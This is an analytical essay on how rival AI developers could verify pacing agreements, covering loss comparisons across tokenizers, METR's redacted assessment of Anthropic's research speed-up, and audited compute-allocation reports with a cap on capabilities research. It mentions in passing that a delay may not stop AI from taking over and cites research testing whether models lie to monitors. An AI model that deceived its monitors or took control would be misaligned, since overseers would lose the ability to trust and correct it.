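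If the statement holds for Anthropic's strongest models, it suggests that better methods account for much of their progress. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would then have done little to slow the company down in 2026. Anthropic could publish one compute figure for each model, and the rule used to calculate it, in a few lines, and rivals would learn far more from that than from the statement.

### Comparing loss between companies

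Even if OpenAI and Anthropic trusted each other completely, they could not yet use the same limit on loss, because they divide text into tokens differently. Longer tokens are harder to predict, since the model has to get more text right at once. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers Anthropic's loss per token and would make its models look closer to any fixed limit.

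Suppose two companies test their base models on the same 1,000 bytes of code. A byte is the amount of computer storage that an ordinary letter takes up.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 320 |
| Average loss per token | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Total loss | 200 | 208 |
| Loss per byte | 0.200 | 0.208 |

Company B has the lower loss per token, so a limit of 0.70 per token would put it in breach but not Company A, even though Company A has the better model. The probability a model assigns to a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm of that product is the sum of their logarithms. Company A's model has a lower total loss, so it assigns the whole text a higher probability, regardless of how many tokens the text is split into.

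Dividing the total by the number of bytes puts both companies' figures in the same unit. Company A's limit of 0.70 per token comes to 175 for the whole text, or 0.175 per byte, which is equivalent to 0.55 per token for Company B. OpenAI employees replied to objections like Davidmanheim's by saying that the adjustment isn't hard, and they are right, because it only requires counting the tokens and bytes.

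Tokens may also distort OpenAI's own curve. The company changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens held 5% more of the test code on average, GPT-4o's 0.904 would equal 0.861 in GPT-4's units. An improvement of 0.006 would then grow to about 0.05, more than two years' worth at METR's slower rate. Some of the flat stretch before 2026 could therefore come from the change in units.

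Loss per byte only allows a fair comparison if both companies test on the same text, and at present each uses its own code. Private code is unlikely to have entered the training data through other people's copies, but a rival can't repeat the test without the code, which neither company is likely to share. Public text is available to both, but a model may have seen it in training. Newly written text would avoid both problems for a while. So would a secret collection held by an outside evaluator, who could run the test inside each company and report only the loss per byte.

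The kind of text used to measure loss could matter too. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that OpenAI measures loss on code while developers have been training newer models on more code, so part of the fall in loss may reflect the additional training on code rather than general ability. Patel and Han gave up on loss for the same reason. Ivanov tested the objection by measuring the loss of his open-weight models on three mixtures of text: web pages, code and miscellaneous material, all written after the models' training data ended. The results agreed closely, and his main finding hardly changed.

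That result is reassuring about code in general, but less so about OpenAI's test. Each of Ivanov's mixtures combined three collections of text, and the agreement was not always as strong between individual collections. OpenAI's test set comes from a single company's code and is, as OpenAI acknowledges, small. A shared test would be safer with text from many sources, including some that neither company chose.

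## An outside assessor with inside access, and the effect of grouping models

An outsider who works inside a company and sees its records can answer questions that a published chart leaves open. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its assessment on 5 November. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speed-up was due to AI. This is probably the closest anyone has come to the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed and the outside audits in the Accord, although METR was not checking a promise to a rival.

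### What METR saw and what it could publish

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on headcount and AI use, forecasts for a future model, and about fifteen interviews with staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which also covers pretraining, reinforcement learning and "training compute in each domain". METR therefore seems to have known how much compute Anthropic put into each kind of training, which rivals would also want to know under a limit on loss.

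Only METR's conclusion from these data seems to be public. METR is confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. This rules out the simplest explanation, but a rival could not use it to check whether a company stayed under a compute ceiling. A company whose largest run quadruples every year could go from 5 × 10^25 FLOP to 2 × 10^26, breaking a ceiling of 10^26, without any change in its growth rate.

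METR had planned to verify how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A cap on capabilities research would depend on this check. It may still happen, because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the company's own figures for compute allocation and says that embedded evaluators from several organisations will monitor such measures.

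Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's agreement, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. METR's list of what it saw but could not describe includes key intermediate measures, estimates of how much training methods had improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. One published interview quote has "[redacted non-AI factor]" in place of an Anthropic researcher's favoured explanation for the speed-up.

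METR reports that Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers go faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Any agreement between rivals would face the same problem, since the evidence most likely to convince a competitor may also be the most useful to it. The competitor would have to accept the assessor's conclusion without seeing the evidence.

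METR in turn relied on Anthropic for records and interviews. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. This arrangement was reasonable for a study of research speed. To verify a compute report, an assessor would also need to take chip logs directly from the company's systems, because a total can look plausible even if the company has left out a run.

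### How METR reached "about twice as fast"

Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and results that someone can grade. METR said it would not be surprised if the actual pace were 1.3 times or 3 times the old one.

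The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models by date and found that the line was 1.9 times as steep after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to make assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, and other reasonable assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Brinsa, METR said most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. At 1.1 there would be hardly any speed-up to explain, so METR's conclusion depends heavily on the evidence Anthropic redacted.

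METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers disagreed on how much was due to AI, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

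The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless with this much uncertainty. Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but it gave readers the wrong impression of how close the company was to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the difference in wording, which is a good reason to give assessors the private version.

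### The same scores on different charts

Two days after METR published its assessment, the LessWrong user dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw the AECI chart with different groups of models. dprkay was concerned that METR's trend lines pushed readers towards one interpretation (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). Anthropic's Sonnet models are mid-sized, its Opus models are larger, and its Mythos family, which arrived in 2026, is larger still. METR's chart also includes unreleased models, labelled with numbers instead of names.

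| Models included | What the scores seem to show |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's released and unreleased models (METR's main analysis) | the line becomes 1.9 times as steep after October 2025 |
| Models from all developers (METR) | the line becomes 1.4 times as steep |
| Anthropic's public models only | a one-off jump when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in pace, is a possible reading |
| No Sonnet models | a jump at Mythos, then a line 1.63 times as steep as before |
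| No Sonnet models, with the change ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview | a jump, then a line 1.69 times as steep |
| Opus models, with neither Mythos nor most Sonnet models | Opus scores rise by 34.8 points a year, faster than Mythos at 27 to 29 |

dprkay also drew a version with only the largest family available at each date, which means Opus models at first and Mythos models later. A chart like this treats the switch to a bigger kind of model as ordinary progress over time. If Anthropic had built a model of that size a year earlier, the same chart would have shown the break a year earlier, even with no change in its research.

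The ten-week delay, which allows for the time researchers need to learn to use a new model and train another with its help, hardly changes the slope.

Opus models improve faster than Mythos models, so Opus would soon overtake Mythos if both lines continued. dprkay suggests this is partly because Anthropic can now distill Mythos into Opus. If so, some of the Opus progress in the chart that leaves out Mythos came from training Mythos.

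Someone looking only at the chart of released models could argue for the most reassuring interpretation, that Mythos was a one-off step and the pace was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz agrees, though he was always sceptical of that interpretation. The unreleased models make it hard to defend. METR also relied on them in its published answer to the one-off explanation, saying that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a single jump.

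dprkay accepts that this rules out a jump on its own. But a jump combined with a line 1.63 times as steep also fits the data quite well, and METR's answer does not exclude that. An invented example shows why it matters. Suppose scores used to rise by 15 points a year and rose by 28.5 in the latest year, 1.9 times as much, with a bigger model arriving halfway through.

| Interpretation | Where the 28.5 points came from | Expected gain next year |
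|---|---|---|
| A steeper line | steady progress at the new pace | 28.5 |
| A jump, then a line 1.63 times as steep | 7.5 at the old pace, 8.8 from the jump, 12.2 at the new pace | 24.5 |
| A jump only | 15 at the old pace, 13.5 from the jump | 15 |

The first two forecasts are close, so either should worry someone who thinks AI is improving too fast. But they suggest somewhat different remedies. If the jump came from training a much larger model, a ceiling on run size could have prevented it. That ceiling would do much less about a steeper line caused by faster research.

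Training compute figures for each model would do much to settle the question. dprkay finds it hard not to assume a jump, because Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7. METR's statement about training compute could mean that Mythos Preview used no more compute than the earlier trend predicted. In that case, dprkay suggests, Opus 4.7 and 4.8 may have used much less, which would make Mythos look like a bigger leap than it was. Or the statement could mean only that faster compute growth does not explain the change in slope. Readers can't tell which interpretation is right, though METR presumably could because it had training compute data.

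All these comparisons involve few models and large errors, and dprkay admits that the pattern could be noise. dprkay's best guess is that Anthropic is now moving at about twice its earlier pace, but that the multiple was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026.

### One company or the whole industry

METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when every developer's models were included. METR said the gap might exist because the index understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

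The blogger nostalgebraist points out that an industry-wide trend can hide separate speed-ups at different companies. Suppose two companies each improve by 15 points a year, and then one doubles its pace to 30. The average rises to 22.5 points, only 1.5 times the old pace. If the second company doubles its pace a year later, the average rises again, and the two sudden changes look like a gradual industry-wide acceleration.

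A chart that shows only the best model from any company can hide even more. If the company that speeds up starts 10 points behind, it needs eight months to catch up, and until then its faster progress does not appear on the chart. The separate lines are more useful for an agreement between companies, because each company promises to control only its own pace.

Epoch AI found a similar effect when it grouped models by type. On three of four measures of ability, the best overall fit used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But several other curves also fitted well on individual measures, and the fourth measure showed no acceleration. The two groups also don't divide cleanly. Developers began to use more reinforcement learning and let models think for longer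 at about the same time, so a label such as "reasoning model" may cover several changes.

### What a chart of training budgets would have to say

The same problems would affect a chart of compute. Suppose a company releases a large model in January, trained with 10^26 FLOP, and a small one in July, trained with 3 × 10^25. In December it finishes a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and keeps it for its own researchers. An accurate chart of releases would show training compute falling by 70%, while an equally accurate chart of the largest models, including unreleased ones, would show it growing fivefold.

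Readers need to know whether each point on a chart represents a base model, a released product, or a checkpoint, which is a copy of a model saved during training. METR's chart has two unreleased models, Model 2 and Model 3 Early, that share dates with public ones. dprkay takes each to be a different checkpoint of the same pretrained model as its public counterpart. The scores differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. On a compute chart, counting the shared pretraining in both models' totals would make one large run look like two.

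Dates also need to be consistent across models. For an unreleased model, METR used the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. If a chart used that date for some models and the public release date for others, a two-month gap between the two dates would amount to nearly five points of progress, at a rate of 29 points a year. The date employees got access is also much closer than the release date to what a rival needs to check a promise to delay internal use.

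Large and small models should have separate lines on the chart, or at least separate labels. Otherwise a company that releases several small models in a row could appear to have cut its training budget, and one that trains its first large model in two years could appear to have sharply increased it. A company should also include its unreleased models or state that it has left them out.

The safest format is probably a table with one row per run, giving its compute, start and end dates, size class, base model, and whether the result was released. Rivals could then group the runs as they liked. The names could stay secret, since dprkay regrouped Anthropic's models even though METR had labelled the unreleased ones only with numbers. The companies should still agree on the main comparison before anyone reports a figure, because each would otherwise be tempted to choose the one that made it look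 slowest.

Even a complete list of training runs would leave out the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli argues that this omission matters a great deal for METR's result. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, they would have more ideas to test, and the company would have good reason to buy more compute for testing them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed:

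progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Research labour here includes work done by AI. If labour and R&D compute both double, progress doubles. If only labour doubles, progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, which is less than half the increase from doubling both. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's direct share of the speed-up is below 50%, compared with METR's 80%, and that this favours rules that restrict R&D compute.

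The two estimates partly measure different things. METR could reasonably credit AI with the extra compute too, if Anthropic bought it only because AI had made experiments more worthwhile. Tadepalli's argument also depends on how much Anthropic's R&D compute grew, which outsiders can only estimate. Still, METR's finding on training compute does not rule out a large role for compute in general, because a company could keep every training run the same size and speed up its research by running more experiments.

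### How independent the assessor was

METR took no money from Anthropic for the assessment, but it did receive free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also has its own funding, and says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. Its need for access is a bigger source of pressure than money, because it can't do this kind of work without companies' permission. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions.

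The terms have improved during 2026. For a September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit, and METR approved the final text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an agreement that let Anthropic block publication, though Anthropic neither did so nor redacted anything. In the November assessment, METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and Anthropic could only remove non-public information.

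Better terms did not make more of the evidence public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from redactions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. By November, METR had deeper access to Anthropic and could publish much less of what mattered. This may be unavoidable, since more revealing data are also more useful to competitors.

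METR's record suggests that access has not stopped it from criticising Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) said that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with the sample size and questions in a staff survey the report cited. The November review questioned the August report. A rival would have more reason to trust METR's approval because METR has sometimes withheld it.

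An assessor also depends on employees who are willing to talk, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how this can go wrong. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

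The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence does not show who is right. A company has to be able to punish real leaks, and telling an outside assessor something confidential could count as one. But if employees think a frank answer could get them fired, the assessor will learn little beyond what managers choose to show. The assessor might never hear, for example, about a cluster missing from the compute logs. An agreement between developers should therefore state in advance what employees may tell the assessor, and bar companies from punishing them for it.

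## Company-wide compute reports checked by auditors

An employee can report a missing cluster to an assessor only if the company has promised to account for every cluster it uses. Dean and Larsen of the AI Futures Project proposed a reporting system based on such a promise in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026). Each developer would log everything its chips do, publish how its compute divides among different kinds of work, and let an independent auditor check the result. Dean and Larsen call this a verified compute allocation disclosure. Once it works, developers could promise each other to use no more than a fixed share of their compute for capabilities research.

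### From a log entry to a published report

The company starts with a database of every job that runs on its chips. Each entry gives the chip-hours, the type of chip, the dates and times, and who ran the job. A research entry also points to the code and data, to any AI agent that started the job, and to any further jobs or agents that it started. An inference entry also gives the model, the number of tokens, and whether the company will train on the text. The company keeps the text too, unless it has promised the customer not to.

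Dean and Larsen illustrate the database with six invented entries. The GB200 is a recent Nvidia chip, the TPU v7 is Google's and the Trainium2 is Amazon's.

| Kind of job | Chip | Chip-hours | What it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | GB200 | 96,000 | a training script and a collection of web text |
| Serving a customer | TPU v7 | 310 | 41 million tokens |
| Serving a customer | Trainium2 | 0.4 | 52,000 tokens on a smaller model |
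| Internal inference | H100 | 45 | 6.2 million tokens on a preview of the next model |
| Monitoring | H100 | 8 | a misuse detector, over 41 million tokens |
| Research | GB200 | 12,400 | evaluation code and reinforcement learning tasks |

An auditor could cross-check some of these entries. For example, the misuse detector read 41 million tokens, which matches the larger of the two customer jobs. An auditor's time is best spent on the two research jobs, which account for more than 99% of the chip-hours in the table.

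Next, the company converts its chip-hours to a single unit, such as hours on an H100. The conversion rate can matter a lot. Suppose a company serves customers on 600,000 H100s and does all its capabilities research on 100,000 newer chips. Each newer chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 with 16-bit numbers, and 5 times as fast when both chips use their least precise format.

| How the company counts a new chip | Capabilities research as a share of compute |
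|---|---|
| as one H100 | 14% |
| as 2.5 H100s | 29% |
| as 5 H100s | 45% |

The company would meet a 15% cap under the first count but use about three times its allowance under the last. Dean and Larsen therefore propose that companies publish their conversion rates. Companies negotiating a cap should also agree on the rates in advance, since each would prefer rates that suit its own mix of chips.

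The company then sorts the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, partly with AI and partly by hand, and estimates how much of its compute sat idle. Idle compute includes spare chips kept ready in case others fail, chips under repair, and new racks not yet in use.

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the result about every two weeks. Each report would contain:

- the share of compute that went to each kind of work
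- the methods the company and the auditor used
- an estimate of the error, with any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve
- the conversion rates between chips
- descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that the company did not count as capabilities work, drawn at random so that bigger projects are more likely to appear

They would first put the report in the safety framework that SB 53 already requires, then move it as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as a company's financial disclosures. They expect this would make companies check themselves, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure they weren't signing something false.

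In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026), another member of the group, divides the audit into two parts. The auditor has to confirm that the compute it can see is used as the company claims, and that the company isn't using any other compute. To check the first, the auditor can open a sample of jobs and read the code. To check the second, it can compare the company's list of chips with purchase records, electricity bills and invoices from cloud companies. All of this evidence consists of records that a determined company could falsify, so hardware that can prove what a chip computed would make the audit stronger.

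### Why other limits need the same check

Lifland argues that almost every limit short of switching the chips off depends on an audited, company-wide compute report, including limits that don't mention compute. Without one, a company could do whatever a rule forbids on machines that nobody is watching.

To verify that a company is delaying internal use of a new model, an auditor needs to know that no internal job is running the model, which means knowing about every internal job and being able to tell internal jobs from customer jobs. The auditor also has to rule out that staff are getting the same help through an ordinary customer account or from another company's model. If a rule requires approval before large training runs, the auditor has to know that no unmonitored data centre is training a model without approval. A company could also follow a safety requirement, such as an agreement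 that models must reason in text people can read, on most of its chips and ignore it on the rest.

Compute can also move between projects without anyone hiding anything. In August 2026 OpenAI found early signs that a model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted work on it to more secure systems. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published in September, reports how its reinforcement learning compute changed in the week after the restrictions. Compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but compute for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that compute under new controls will naturally flow to other uses within research. A rival who looked only at Astra would have seen a sharp slowdown, even though a company-wide report would have shown almost no change.

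Lifland would also rather slow research as a whole than delay training runs. Better methods would accumulate during a delay, as Stein-Perlman warned they would under a limit on loss. Lifland calls this a software overhang and adds that someone could steal the unused methods.

The argument is stronger for a complete inventory of chips, which nearly any promise would need, than for sorting all the work into capabilities and everything else. To check that no company trains a model above 10^27 FLOP, an auditor has to know about every cluster and recognise a large training run, but doesn't have to decide whether a small experiment was safety research. Companies could therefore start with the inventory and add the sorting later, though they could not enforce a cap on capabilities research until they had both. Lifland describes the group's confidence as medium and says that auditors need the records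 more than the public does. The purpose of publishing them is to let a company that slows down prove it to everyone else.

### The example company and the 15% cap

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of what a company might report today, alongside a version in which the company has cut capabilities work to 20%.

| Use of compute | Today | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
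| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer traffic that feeds training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguards (models that check for misuse) | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| **All capabilities work** | **66%** | **20%** |

The 2% is compute the company used to answer customers' questions before training a model on the exchanges or on a paraphrase of them. Dean and Larsen describe this traffic as part of serving customers, but the shares add up to 100% only if it is separate from the 19%, so customers probably account for 21% in all. The company has to add the 2% to the 64%, which gives 66%. Otherwise, it could produce training data and report the compute as customer service. The 1% in the last column is the difference between the 20% and the 19% that Dean and Larsen give.

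Idle chips count toward the company's total compute, so they lower the share that goes to capabilities work. Without them, that share would be 71% instead of 66%. A company that had just received many new chips could lower its share without changing its research, so it helps that the report lists idle compute separately.

Larsen and Dean analyse a stricter cap than the one in the table. They estimate that limiting capabilities work to 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (a period of extremely fast recursive self-improvement) by a year. They call the estimate rough, and it depends on when the cap starts and whether companies keep to it.

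A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Going from 66% to 15% cuts capabilities compute by a factor of 4.4. You reports that spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If their compute grows at the same rates, 15% of the total will equal 66% of today's total after about 13 months at Anthropic and 16 months at OpenAI. After that, each company would have more compute for capabilities research than it has now. The amount would keep growing, but would stay a little over a year behind where it would have been without the cap.

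The delay is limited because the cap applies only to a share of compute, so a company could shorten the delay by buying chips faster. To hold research compute constant, a company whose total compute grows fourfold a year would have to lower its cap from 15% to below 4% after one year and below 1% after two.

Progress would slow by less than compute is cut. In the formula Tadepalli uses, progress depends on R&D compute raised to the power 0.45, so a 4.4-fold cut with the same amount of research labour would leave progress at about half its previous pace. The actual slowdown should be larger, because much of the labour now comes from AI agents, and the compute they use for capabilities research would count towards the cap.

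The cap would not prevent large training runs either. A company with a million H100s could still use 150,000 of them for capabilities work. Over the 93 days of the hypothetical run, at 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The cap's main effect would be to make the company choose between a run of that size and its experiments.

Larsen and Dean say a one-year delay would most likely not prevent AI from taking over. They want governments to use the time to set up something more lasting, such as their own group's Plan A or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Plan S, both of which involve international agreements.

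### Which work counts as capabilities research

The 66% figure depends on how the company classifies its research. In August, Lifland and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by proposing that companies be required to publish their safety work, so that nobody had to judge it. Dean and Larsen's November proposal instead relies on a definition that counts any compute that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety. They admit that many cases are unclear, but say the exact line matters little as long as companies can't make large gains through permitted work.

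Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, worked on the definition in more detail. They want it to meet three requirements:

- Cutting the compute for capabilities activities substantially must slow AI progress substantially.
- This must still be true when companies change or relabel their work to avoid the definition.
- The rules must be simple enough that reasonable experts mostly agree on how to classify a given activity, even if they disagree about how useful it is.

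Counting everything an AI company does is a very simple definition that meets all three. Westover and Sheffield don't recommend it, because they want companies to be able to spend the rest of their compute on safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and knowledge about what the models can do. Their definition therefore excludes many kinds of work, including narrow safety activities and narrow product development. Westover and Sheffield would drop either or both of those two exclusions if auditors found them too hard to judge.

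They also accept that the definition will misclassify some work, and would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up progress. They are less concerned with how it classifies activities that use very little compute.

Dropping the exclusions would make little difference today but a large one under a cap. If all the "other research" in the example counted, the company's capabilities share would rise from 66% to 70% now, and from 20% to 31% after the cut. A company that has to shrink its capabilities work also has a strong incentive to expand its "other research", so the disputed work will grow just when its classification starts to matter.

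Some safety research also improves models. For example, training a model to admit when it doesn't know something makes it safer, but also makes it a better research assistant. Under both definitions, this work should count as capabilities research. Only narrower work, such as testing whether a model will lie to its monitors, would clearly be exempt. This rule could discourage some safety research, since a company at its limit would have to give up a capabilities experiment to make room for it. But a looser rule would be easy to abuse, because the company does the first round of sorting itself and could describe almost any training method as making a model more reliable.

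Compute used by internal coding agents should count when they work on capabilities research, because Dean and Larsen include the inference behind that research. The same agent may repair a billing page and a training script on the same day, which makes its compute hard to classify. The log helps, since each entry for internal inference points to any research jobs the agent launched. But ignoring small amounts of compute is riskier for agents than for most other work, because an agent can find a better training method using very few chip-hours. A cap on compute would hardly affect such work until someone tested the method at scale.

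A new phone app would clearly be narrow product development. But for most frontier developers the model is the product, and training it to write better code for customers also makes it better at writing code for AI research. That training should count as AI R&D. Work that reduces the compute needed to run a model should also count, even if the company does it to lower its prices, because the company can then generate more training data with the same chips.

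An evaluation can serve both safety and capabilities work. A company might run a set of hacking tasks to find out whether a model is too dangerous to release, then use the scores to choose data for the next model. The last of Dean and Larsen's six invented log entries combines evaluation code with reinforcement learning tasks. It takes 12,400 chip-hours, 11% of the total, so the capabilities share would be 99.7% if the job counted as capabilities work and 88% if it didn't. An auditor could ask who received the results. If the people who choose training methods got them, the job should count as capabilities work. Many evaluations are so small that their classification doesn't matter.

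### How far off an audited report could be

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would put companies under great pressure to evade it. They worry most about compute missing from the log and capabilities work that the company labels as something else.

A developer can leave compute out of its report without hiding a data centre. Customers can also use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run the models on their own chips and share the revenue. Epoch AI finds it unclear whether that compute belongs to the developer. Including it would raise the share of compute used for serving customers and lower the share used for capabilities, so two companies doing the same research could report different figures. Before the first report, an agreement needs a rule on whether to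 count this compute.

Dean and Larsen warn that once companies have a target to meet, some of the worst errors, such as filing compute under the wrong category, could occur without anyone deliberately deceiving the auditor. They recommend that companies explicitly state that they are not using outside compute for capabilities work or filing capabilities work under other categories. A company that had been careless would then have to check its compute use before signing. They also list deception by executives and conspiracies among staff that the leadership doesn't know about as risks.

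The random sample of 30 projects should catch sizeable misfiling. Suppose a company reports that 11% of its compute went to other research, as in the example after the cut, but one of those 11 percentage points was really capabilities work. Each draw has a 1 in 11 chance of landing on a misfiled project:

1 − (10/11)^30 = 0.94

So there is a 94% chance that at least one appears in the report. If only 0.1 percentage points were misfiled, the chance would fall to 24%, though a new sample every two weeks would raise it to over 99% within a year. Even if the sample includes the project, the auditor could miss it because the company writes the descriptions. The auditor would have to compare them with the code.

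Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditor. If this means 6% of the reported figure, the error hardly matters, since a company that reports 15% would be using 15.9% at most. If it means six percentage points of the company's compute, a company that reports 15% might be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. Its rivals would then have to insist on a reported share of 9% or less to be sure the true share was no more than 15%.

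Even on the less favourable reading, most of the slowdown would remain. With compute growing fourfold a year, a company that cut its capabilities share from 66% to 21% would be delayed by about ten months. An honest rival that cut its share to 15% would be delayed by about thirteen, which would leave it three months behind. Rivals might accept that if they expected a slowdown of a year, but a three-month lead could be decisive if progress was fast enough.

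An error of six percentage points would matter much more for a ceiling on run size. The hidden run described earlier, which just exceeds 10^26 FLOP, occupies 3% of a fleet of a million H100s, so a company could hide two such runs at once within that error. To enforce such a ceiling, the auditor would have to look for individual runs rather than rely on the shares alone.

### Objections and alternatives

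The most direct disagreement is about whether to restrict compute at all. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger would rather stop companies from using their newest models internally. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) is Lifland and Dean's reply, written under their usernames. It compares the 15% type of cap with a rule that lets companies use only models of a certain age for AI research, and with a freeze that bars models above a fixed level of ability from that work.

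The post rates caps as about equal to these rules or slightly better, but says this view could change. A cap slows research immediately, while a delay or freeze has more benefit in the long run, so the two would work best together. If one proved much easier to get adopted, Lifland would support that one. Hubinger's approach would still require the reports, since an auditor would have to know which models the company's internal jobs were running.

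An economic model raises a different doubt, about where compute for safety should come from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. A regulator wants to reduce the chance of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and how late any new ability can arrive. In the standard version of the model, moving compute from customers to safety, with most of the shift early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is lower to begin with. Among the rules Gan tested that also cut capabilities research, the best lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point.

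In Larsen and Dean's example, by contrast, most of the compute taken from capabilities goes to customers. If Gan is right, a company could get much of the benefit while developing new abilities on the same dates as before. But Gan's model sets deadlines for those abilities, so the result may not apply to a cap strict enough to cause a year's delay. The result also depends on how quickly extra compute makes AI safer, which nobody has measured well. Gan's policy would need company-wide reports too, to confirm that the compute went to safety.

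Gan's model also supports Westover and Sheffield's decision to exempt only narrow safety work. Among the rules with fixed shares, committing to a share before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless that research also advances capabilities.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains more broadly that nobody knows what pacing means or how to carry it out. Leicht argues that it is easy to say AI should go more slowly, and much harder to defend any of the flawed mechanisms for slowing it down. Leicht still expects governments to try, and fears they will choose a bad mechanism if nobody has prepared a better one. Dean and Larsen's mechanism is at least specific enough to test. They published it quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail, so a trial at one company, with no cap attached, would be a sensible next step.

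### What developers publish now

No developer seems to have publicly accepted or rejected the proposal. Anthropic came closest two months earlier, when it began publishing its own measurements. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" and a possible way to pace AI development.

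According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute from 13 to 20 July, and AI-driven research took about 12%. The example company devotes a similar share of its research, 4 of 68 points or 5.9%, to work outside capabilities. Anthropic also discussed reserving compute for safety and limiting the share available to AI research agents, but did not commit to a ceiling.

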